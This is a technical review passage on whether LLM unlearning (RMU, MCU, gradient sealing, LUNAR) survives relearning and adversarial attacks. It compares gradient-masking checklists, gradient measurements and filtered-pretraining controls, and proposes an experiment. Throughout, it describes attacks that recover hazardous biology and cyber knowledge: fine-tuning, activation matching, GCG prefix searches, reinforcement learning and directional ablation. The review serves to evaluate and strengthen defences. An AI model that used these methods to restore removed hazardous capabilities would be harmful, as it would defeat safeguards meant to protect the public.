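A method from 2026 tries to make unlearning harder to reverse by changing where it takes place. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* breaks a model's activations down into principal components, directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variation. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes those, and relearning restores them first. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change that relearning undoes along component k after T steps is

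recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σₖ²·T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that component and c is a constant. By the time relearning has undone 99% of the change along one component, it has undone only 4.5% along another with a hundredth of the variance.

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) therefore removes the average activation and the dominant components before it computes the unlearning loss, which concentrates the changes in the minor components. According to the formula, this delays recovery, which still approaches 100% if training continues long enough. The paper also argues that resistance can last because minor components mostly carry details specific to one text. Gradients from different training texts therefore tend to cancel out, and an attacker can't reconstruct the details of texts they don't have.

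The attacks were a good test of resistance to fine-tuning because the attacker trained on 80% of the forgotten facts and the model was scored on the other 20%, which were chosen to share as little information with the first group as possible. Adding MCU to RMU alone lowered the scores only slightly. After relearning, the biology score was 48.7% with MCU and 49.8% without it, and the cybersecurity score was 53.9% with MCU and 54.6% without it.

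MCU helped more in combination with two other techniques. MLP breaking makes the outputs of a model's feed-forward blocks perpendicular to what they were, and CIR removes widely shared directions from the weight updates. The paper also tested this combination against the adaptive attack mentioned earlier, which trains the unlearned model to match the original's activations. The scores after each attack on Llama-3.1-8B were as follows:

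| Unlearning method | Cybersecurity, ordinary relearning | Cybersecurity, matched activations | Biology, ordinary relearning | Biology, matched activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 57.0% | 58.6% | 69.0% | 64.7% |
| MLP breaking and CIR | 37.2% | 35.8% | 29.7% | 31.8% |
| MLP breaking, CIR and MCU | 31.6% | 28.7% | 26.4% | 28.0% |

The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biology. The adaptive attack raised the full combination's scores by only 2.9 points in cybersecurity and 4.1 in biology, while MMLU stayed within a point of the original score. No other method in this section kept its protection under an adaptive attack, so this is the best evidence so far that unlearning can remove something that fine-tuning doesn't easily restore.

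The paper describes the adaptive attacker as strictly stronger, but matching activations did worse than ordinary relearning in three of the six comparisons. This is a reason for caution, because an attack designed for a defence should do at least as well as the standard one. The cause may partly be objective mismatch, this time in a weight-space attack. The attack's loss is squared distance, which gives large components more weight than small ones, so minor errors in the dominant components could outweigh the differences that MCU introduced.

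The test sets were also small. The biology benchmark had 144 questions, so the held-out fifth contained about 29, and each question was worth more than three percentage points. The paper includes no attacks that use prompts or change the activations, and it does not include the adaptive attack on RMU with MCU. The resistance could come from erasure or from slow optimisation, and the paper's own formula describes slow optimisation.

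### Sealing the gradients

Gradient sealing aims at the gradients directly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, wanted to stop a released model from learning a forbidden subject, whether or not it had known the subject before. They start from a bound on what an attacker can gain from one small training step:

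gain ≤ η·K·‖g‖ + a term of order η²

Here η is the learning rate, K is an upper bound on how quickly the forbidden ability can change with the weights, and g is the part of the attacker's gradient that points in directions relevant to that ability. If g is small, the first step restores little of the ability.

The method makes the gradient small by using the gates inside the model's feed-forward blocks. A gate passes its input u through a smooth curve called SiLU, and the gradient for the gate's weights is proportional to the slope of that curve. The slope is 0.5 at u = 0 but only about −0.05 at u = −4, and it approaches zero as u falls further. The defender first trains a disposable copy of the model on forbidden material to see which gates respond most. The defender then trains the original model so that forbidden material pushes those gates' inputs far below zero. Additional loss terms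 suppress forbidden answers and preserve ordinary ones.

This method masks gradients deliberately. Its protection depends on the gates staying closed during an attack, but the bound covers only a single step, and each step can change the gates. Li, Wang and colleagues measured this on a small Qwen model, using TOFU's invented authors. Sealing lowered the average size of the slope at the selected gates from 0.400 to 0.308. Ten rounds of fine-tuning raised it to 0.374, undoing about 70% of the reduction. Even before the attack, only 3.3% of the measured inputs were beyond the threshold.

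In the same experiment, the sealed model's score for reproducing the forbidden answers rose by 2.0 points, from 3.4% to 5.4%, while the undefended model's rose by 0.9 points, from 6.0% to 6.9%. The sealed model ended lower because it started lower, not because it learned more slowly. Li, Wang and colleagues also say that the comparison doesn't establish slower learning. On the largest Qwen model, when the defence and attack used different texts, the score after five rounds was 92.9% with sealing and 90.9% without defence.

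The WMDP results look better, but the simplest explanation is that the new fine-tuning attack was weak. After 125 steps, the sealed version of Zephyr-7B scored 34.1% on biology and the undefended model 65.4%. Plain RMU did about as well as sealing, at 34.8%, and all eight defences that the paper compared with sealing, including RMU, stayed below 40%. These low scores are hard to reconcile with the finding that five examples brought an RMU version of Zephyr to 62.4%, although the two studies used different RMU models and trained different parts of the weights.

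All the attacks on gradient sealing used fixed, ordinary fine-tuning, with the same settings for every defence within each experiment, so none was adaptive. An attack that fails to break RMU can't show that sealing adds anything. TAR's history also suggests that a defence against gradients isn't seriously tested until an attacker repairs the optimisation.

### Rewarding the right answers

LUNAR, another relative of RMU, retrains a single weight matrix to redirect activations on forgotten subjects towards a region where the model responds that it doesn't know. The LUNAR paper reports that the method resisted several attacks that used access to the weights. An informal audit posted online used reinforcement learning to test it on a Llama-2-7B model that had unlearned synthetic legal contracts.

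The attack sampled several replies to each question, scored them by how much their wording overlapped with the true answer, and trained the model to make the higher-scoring ones more likely, without ever showing it a correct answer to copy. Before training, a single reply was right about 5% of the time, but at least one of 16 replies was right about 30% of the time. After five rounds, a single reply was right 60% of the time. Most of the weight changes were in layers before the one LUNAR had edited, so the training apparently bypassed the redirection and left it in place.

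The audit was adaptive, since the attack was chosen in the expectation that a change at a single point would be easy to bypass. It is still weak evidence about masking, because reinforcement learning follows gradients on the weights just as ordinary fine-tuning does, but with a different objective. The audit also did not include ordinary fine-tuning for comparison. Even if ordinary fine-tuning had failed where reinforcement learning succeeded, the difference in objectives would have been a better explanation than bad gradients.

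The rewards also carried information about the answers, because the audit scored the model on the forgotten questions themselves. A model can eventually learn an answer by having its guesses checked. Much of the knowledge was probably already present, though, since removing one direction from the activations restored every answer without any training. Measuring how much the rewards taught the model would require running the same attack on a Llama-2 model that had never seen the contracts.

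## The gradient-masking checklists applied to these cases

Research on adversarial examples has produced several checklists for spotting masked gradients, but nobody seems to have worked through one for RMU. The published experiments answer only some of the checklists' questions and leave out some of the attacks they call for. The checklists also rely on facts about images that don't hold for text.

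### Five signs, from pixels to tokens

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if a gradient attack on an image classifier is working properly:

- One-step attacks beat iterative ones. An iterative attack recomputes the gradient after every small step, so it should do better than an attack that takes one large step. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. A white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack, so the extra access should never hurt.
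- Attacks without a limit fall short of 100%. An attacker who may change an image as much as they like can turn a cat into a dog, so no classifier should resist.
- Random sampling succeeds where gradients fail. If 100,000 random points near an image include an adversarial example, a gradient attack should have found one too.
- A larger limit does not help. It permits every change that a smaller limit does and many more, so the attack should succeed clearly more often.

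For images, the limit is usually how far the attacker may change each pixel. The closest equivalent for text is the number of tokens the attacker may add or replace, and the sign about larger limits applies to it fairly well. The sign still needs careful interpretation, because a longer string is also harder to optimise. When Schwinn and colleagues attacked a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, 20 adversarial vectors recovered less than one did. Experimenters tend to raise the number of search steps instead of the token limit, which gives the attacker more time but no new inputs to choose from.

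One-step attacks are possible on text but not very informative. An attacker could compute the gradient once and replace every token in the added string with its top-ranked alternative. But a gradient predicts the effect of small changes, and swapping one token for another is a large change. Such an attack would fail against most models, so its failure against RMU would mean little. An iterative attack can also do worse than its first step if the loss doesn't track correct answers, because further steps may lower the loss while making the answer worse, which is a problem unrelated to gradients.

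Random sampling is a much weaker test for text than for images. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens, and most of them are meaningless. The space of possible images is also enormous, but neighbouring images look alike and tend to get similar scores, which isn't true of strings that differ by a word. A fairer test would make random changes to the hazardous question or to a string that almost works.

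Of the checklist items, the comparison between black-box and white-box attacks applies least well to language models. On images, low-compute gradient attacks break defences far more effectively than people can. For language models, Nasr and colleagues found the reverse. On a subset of their defences, human red teamers collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. They consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work on the words directly. It is therefore normal for a black-box attack to beat GCG, even on a model that nobody suspects of gradient masking. The result would point to masking only if the gap were much wider on the unlearned model than on an ordinary safety-trained one.

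Removing the limit causes a different problem, because an attacker who can write anything can put the answer in the prompt, and one with unlimited embedding vectors can do the same less visibly. 100% is also the wrong ceiling, since the original Zephyr-7B answers only about 64% of the WMDP biology questions correctly.

Two of the signs also assume that a successful attack exists. An image classifier always has inputs that fool it if the attacker may change the image freely, but an unlearned model may have no input that brings the knowledge out, except one that contains it. If RMU had erased the knowledge, an unlimited attack that didn't supply the answer would not always succeed and a larger limit would not help, even with good gradients, so these two results can't distinguish masking from erasure. The other three signs each involve an attack that succeeds, so they would also be evidence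 that the knowledge is still there.

### The verdicts on RMU

| Sign | Evidence on RMU | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | No published one-step attack | Untested |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box ones | Human red teamers beat GCG, but over several turns. With one message, gradient-free attacks had no clear advantage, and enhanced GCG beat two dialogue attacks in biology. | Confounded |
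| Attacks without a limit fall short of 100% | Che and colleagues attacked the embeddings but limited the size of the change | Untested |
| Random sampling succeeds where gradients fail | Blind changes to characters barely raised the score of the checkpoint that enhanced GCG broke | Absent |
| A larger limit does not help | Longer GCG runs failed, but nobody varied the length of the string with everything else fixed | Confounded |

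None of the signs of gradient masking is clearly present. Only one, the success of random changes, is clearly absent. Its absence is weak evidence against masking, because random changes would also fail if working inputs were rare, whether or not the gradients were masked.

Taken literally, the sign about black-box attacks appears for both RMU models in the cybersecurity results of *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, but both differences are smaller than the sampling error. On Zephyr-7B, dialogue injection scored 31.8% and enhanced GCG 31.0%, a difference of about 16 questions out of 1,987. On Llama-3-8B, both dialogue attacks beat enhanced GCG by about two questions. The sign is much stronger for ELM on Zephyr, where Crescendo raised the biology score to 54.1%, against 49.3% for enhanced GCG. This part of the checklist would therefore flag ELM before RMU, although ELM does not inject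 noise. A more likely explanation than gradient masking is that enhanced GCG suits ELM less well, since Łucki and colleagues built it around RMU's noise.

A black-box attack can also beat a white-box attack by leaking answers in its prompts. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* originally included PAIR, but the language model that writes PAIR's prompts sometimes put the answer into them. The researchers could catch this, but they could not reliably catch subtler hints that steered the unlearned model towards the right option, so they dropped the attack. If they had kept it, PAIR might have beaten enhanced GCG because of these leaks.

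Of the evidence, the long GCG runs by Li and colleagues look most like gradient masking. But the extra steps could also have failed to help because of the string's position or the choice of target phrase.

For circuit breakers, the signs of gradient masking correctly showed that an attack was failing, but not why. In the original evaluation, an embedding attack with no limit on its vectors mostly failed, and on one model it did worse than a black-box attack. Both results were signs of masking, and the defence did turn out to be much weaker than it had seemed. Nasr and colleagues later reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers with reinforcement learning, using another language model to propose the prompts. Schwinn and Geisler also reached 100%, but they did it by following the defended model's own gradients with a better search.

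### Measurements of gradients and loss surfaces

The most direct evidence would be a measurement of how an RMU model's loss changes with its input, but none seems to have been published. Dang and colleagues derived their claim about vanishing gradients from an assumption about the activations, and other groups have measured gradients only with respect to the weights.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured how sensitive a model's loss is to each of its weights before and after unlearning. For weight i, they average the squared gradient over a set of texts:

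Fᵢ = average of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

Here L is the loss for predicting the next token and θᵢ is the weight. They then compare the list of values F from the original model with the list F′ from the unlearned one:

shift = ‖F − F′‖ / ‖F‖

On a Llama-3.1-8B model unlearned with RMU, the shift was 7.1% for hazardous texts, 6.0% for harmless texts from the same fields and 0.2% for Wikipedia articles. If the gradients on hazardous text had vanished, F′ would be close to zero and the shift close to 100%.

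The paper computes the values in log space, so if the figure compares logarithms, a small percentage can represent a larger change in the gradients. For example, a squared gradient of 10⁻¹⁰ has a base-10 logarithm of −10, and a 7% change in that logarithm would multiply or divide the squared gradient by about five. If the gradient had shrunk a thousandfold, the logarithm of its square would have gone from −10 to −16, a 60% change. A general collapse of the weight gradients is therefore unlikely whether the figure compares logarithms or raw values.

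That doesn't settle whether the input gradients are usable. The gradient for a weight depends on its layer's input and on the error signal from later layers. In the layers after the noise, both can be large even if the activations are the same for every hazardous text. The error signal has to pass back through the noisy activations only to reach the layers before the noise and the input. The published figure pools all the layers. If the derivation by Dang and colleagues is right, a breakdown by layer should show much smaller gradients in the early layers on hazardous text. The same calculation could also include the input gradient with almost no extra computation.

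The paper also estimates the curvature of the loss, which changed by 51.7% on hazardous text. Part of that is probably measurement noise, because two methods that left the gradients almost unchanged still showed changes of about 22%.

*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* plots a loss surface for a model unlearned with NPO. The plot shows the loss on the forget set as the weights move along two directions:

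f(x, y) = ℓ(θ + x·r₁ + y·r₂)

The surface is sharp around the unlearned model, where x and y are zero, and becomes smoother with training methods that also improve resistance to relearning. A sharp surface is nearly the opposite of the flat one that would explain GCG's failure against RMU. However, the plot is little help here, because a model's loss can change sharply with its weights and still be flat in its input, and because the plot shows NPO, which adds no noise vector. A similar plot for RMU that varied the embeddings of a hazardous question instead of the weights would be more useful.

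### A defence that passed every check

Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs might miss some cases of masking. Later researchers nevertheless treated the list as a test, and if none of the signs appeared, they claimed that masking was not the main source of a defence's robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

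Their example was Parametric Noise Injection, a defence for image classifiers that adds fresh random noise inside the network every time it runs. The network learns during training how strong the noise should be. The paper that introduced the defence had reported none of the five signs, and Popovic and colleagues relied on that report without repeating the checks. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 100 classes of images with and without the noise. Both versions also had adversarial training. They then measured accuracy under an iterative gradient attack:

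| Maximum change to a pixel | No noise | With noise | With noise, gradients averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |

The noise appeared to add between five and ten points of robustness. When the attacker averaged each gradient over 25 random draws of the noise, the defended network did worse than the one without noise, so all of the apparent gain had come from the noise disrupting the attacker's gradients. The network still classified most images correctly under the smaller change, so masking did not explain the robustness that adversarial training had provided.

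A clean result on the five signs would therefore not rule out gradient masking in RMU, and RMU doesn't have a clean result. Averaging 25 copies of the gradient, which exposed Parametric Noise Injection, doesn't help here. RMU's vector is fixed, so the model gives the same gradient each time it processes the same text. Averaging doesn't help with Random Noise Augmentation either, which Dang and colleagues proposed to stop unlearned models from failing on harmless questions that contain a hazardous word. It adds random noise to the activations on harmless texts, but only during training.

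### Indicators taken from the attack itself

The five signs come from comparing the results of different attacks. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) instead defines six indicators of faults in a single attack. A program can check each indicator, and each has a suggested repair. The last column of the table shows how they apply to RMU.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Relevance to RMU |
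|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is exactly zero, or computing it causes an error | Misses gradients that are tiny but not zero |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by at least 10% on average at points very close to the input | Misses a flat loss |
| Silent success | The attack finds a working input but returns a later one that fails | Unknown for the original GCG test |
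| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss so far is still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | Misses a run that never makes progress |
| Transfer failure | The input works on a substitute model but not on the defended one | Untested |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a limit | Untested |

The first two indicators would probably miss the problem that Dang and colleagues describe. The gradient in the toy model of RMU is 0.0009, which is not zero, and a loss that barely changes is stable. Rounding could reduce the gradient to exactly zero, and the first indicator would then detect it.

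The indicator for incomplete optimisation has a similar gap. It tracks the lowest loss reached so far and measures how much of the total improvement came in the last ten steps. In the run that Dang plotted, the lowest loss may well have come early, and the attack would then be classed as finished. The unconstrained attack is meant to detect a search stuck in a flat region, but on an unlearned model it can fail because no successful input exists.

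For a defence with unstable predictions, Pintor and colleagues recommend that the attacker average over small random changes to the input, which can work even when the defence contains no randomness. Together with two other repairs, this reduced the accuracy under attack of a classifier with a jagged loss surface from 67% to 9%. An attacker could also average over random changes to the embeddings of a question to an RMU model. This would smooth out a jagged surface, but it would help on a flat one only if some of the changes were large enough to leave the flat region.

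Pintor and colleagues' list omits objective mismatch, the best-supported explanation for GCG's failure against RMU. They didn't need it because their loss for image classifiers is low exactly when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants. A simple addition for language models would be to record both the loss and the number of correct answers throughout the search. If the loss falls but the number of correct answers doesn't rise, the problem is the objective. If neither changes, the problem is the gradients, the search or the lack of a working input.

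One of their cases shows how hard it can be to separate the objective from the gradients. Defensive distillation, an early defence for image classifiers, pushes the network's final scores so far apart that the step that turns them into probabilities saturates. The gradient computation then fails numerically, and the classifier appears to keep 95% accuracy under attack. If the attacker computes the loss from the scores instead of the probabilities, this change to the loss repairs the gradient, and accuracy falls to 1%. Enhanced GCG may have done something similar by measuring its main loss before RMU's later layers.

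Pintor and colleagues also caution that a defence that triggers no indicator may still fall to a stronger attack. For each of six published image defences they checked, the unconstrained attack failed on at least two of ten images. They conclude that those evaluations were unreliable, which is a weaker claim than that the defences were broken.

### Standards for attackers

Checklists have not been enough to prevent bad evaluations. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published detailed guidance on testing defences against adversarial examples. According to Pintor and colleagues, researchers mostly neglected it, and in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues found inflated robustness in 13 defences published after it. Some of the original evaluations had simple faults, such as stopping an attack after seven or ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues mainly concluded that an evaluator has to design the attack around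 the particular defence, which no fixed list of attacks can do.

Research on language models has adopted this rule. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) cites Tramèr and colleagues for it and explains that fixed prompts are a poor test because an attacker can find where the defence fails by reading the model's replies and revising the next attempt. Nasr and colleagues add that evaluators should not artificially restrict the attacker's computing power. They argue that a defence is not secure if someone can overcome it by running a GPU cluster for 24 hours.

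The original test of RMU ran GCG on two questions with little adaptation, so it does not meet the standard for an adaptive attack. Enhanced GCG does, and so do the guided changes to a question's wording that Łucki and colleagues tested. Most later groups that reported robustness reused an existing attack, but an attack adapted to one RMU checkpoint may not be adaptive for another model with different training settings.

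Evaluators also need to combine results from several attacks. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* reports each model's highest score under any of its attacks, on the principle that no method should be able to recover something a model has truly unlearned. The highest score is sensible for a developer deciding whether to release a model, but it is less useful for explaining robustness because it discards the differences between attacks that could reveal the cause. An attack that supplies the answers can also raise this score, so the evaluation needs a control.

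### A control for erasure

The best control is a model that never had the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained several such 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out texts about biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. They also trained a model of the same design on unfiltered data and released the models publicly. In their tests, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breakers but did not improve the filtered models' answers about biological threats.

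Their results show how an attack can raise a WMDP score without recovering any knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. A prefix that only made the model favor the longest answer could therefore have produced two thirds of the public RMU model's 24-point gain under enhanced GCG. The remaining eight points would still be well above sampling error. There is no evidence that the prefix worked this way, but nobody has ruled it out by running the same search on a model without the knowledge.

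O'Brien and colleagues saw something similar when they attacked the filtered models' activations. They optimised the attack on 32 questions and tested it on others. Multiple-choice scores rose a good deal, but the attack did not work when the model rated each answer separately, without the alternatives in the prompt. They suspect the attack had taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

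To reduce the problem, they made two stricter versions of the biology test. The first leaves out the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868. The second has 1,076 questions and doesn't show the answer options. The filtered models scored at chance on the second version.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breakers, and the released models include every combination of the two needed for the comparison. They did not test RMU, so someone would have to apply it to both the unfiltered model and a filtered one. RMU's training doesn't reward a model for predicting the forget texts, so it should not teach the filtered model many of the missing facts.

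### The missing experiment

The published attacks on RMU usually changed the objective, the source of the gradient and the choice of inputs at once. A better experiment would vary the objective and the gradient source separately, keeping the inputs and the amount of computation fixed. Every search would optimise a prefix to the question, with the same length and starting text, and select among candidates by running the RMU model itself.

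There would be two objectives. One is the target phrase of standard GCG, and the other is the distance between the RMU model's activations and those of the same model before unlearning. Each objective would have three ways to shortlist replacements:

- The search uses the RMU model's own gradient.
- The search uses a repaired gradient, which it computes in a copy of the model with most of the noise removed.
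- The search draws the shortlist at random, without any gradient.

The repaired gradient follows Athalye and colleagues' approach to shattered gradients, which approximates the defence only when computing the gradient. They found that also using the approximation in the forward pass worked much less well, and sometimes not at all. For RMU, the search would likewise have to test its candidates with all the noise present. The copy used to compute the gradient should also keep a little of the noise, because a gradient from a model with none would not steer the search away from triggering it.

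The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Masked gradients | With the same objective, the repaired gradient or the random shortlist recovers more than the RMU model's own gradient |
| Objective mismatch | Matching activations recovers answers with the model's own gradient, while the target phrase becomes likelier without bringing the answers back |
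| Weak search | The model's own gradient beats the random shortlist, and scores keep rising with more computation |
| Erasure | No search recovers more from the unfiltered model with RMU than from the filtered model with RMU |

If only RMU's later layers mask the gradient, the repair should help searches that optimize for the target phrase but make little difference to searches that use the activation distance, which can be measured before those layers. The last row needs a separate check, because all the searches could also fail if the knowledge is present but no string elicits it. The experiment should therefore include directional ablation on both RMU models. If ablation restored the unfiltered model's score but not the filtered model's, the unfiltered model would still have had knowledge that the prompts failed to elicit.

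On the experiment's 868 questions, a difference of less than about five points between two searches could easily be sampling error. The unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the full biology test, so there would be at most 25 points to recover. Results also vary widely from one search to the next, as they did with the prefixes Łucki and colleagues found for one RMU model, so each combination would need perhaps ten searches from different starting texts.

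Running ten searches for each of the six combinations on both models makes 120 searches. If each took seven hours, as in the original test, they would take 840 hours on one GPU, or about four and a half days on eight. The original test used a model about five times as large, so these searches would probably take less time.

A test that needs much less compute could come first. For each question in a sample of hazardous ones, the test would compute the gradient once and use it to predict how a few hundred possible token replacements would change the loss. It would then compare these predictions with the actual changes, measured with forward passes. The predictions are rough even for ordinary models, so the original model would provide the baseline. If the predicted and actual rankings agreed about equally well on both models, GCG's gradients would be as useful on the RMU model as on the original.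 If the agreement disappeared only on the RMU model, repeating the test in higher numerical precision would show whether rounding was the cause.
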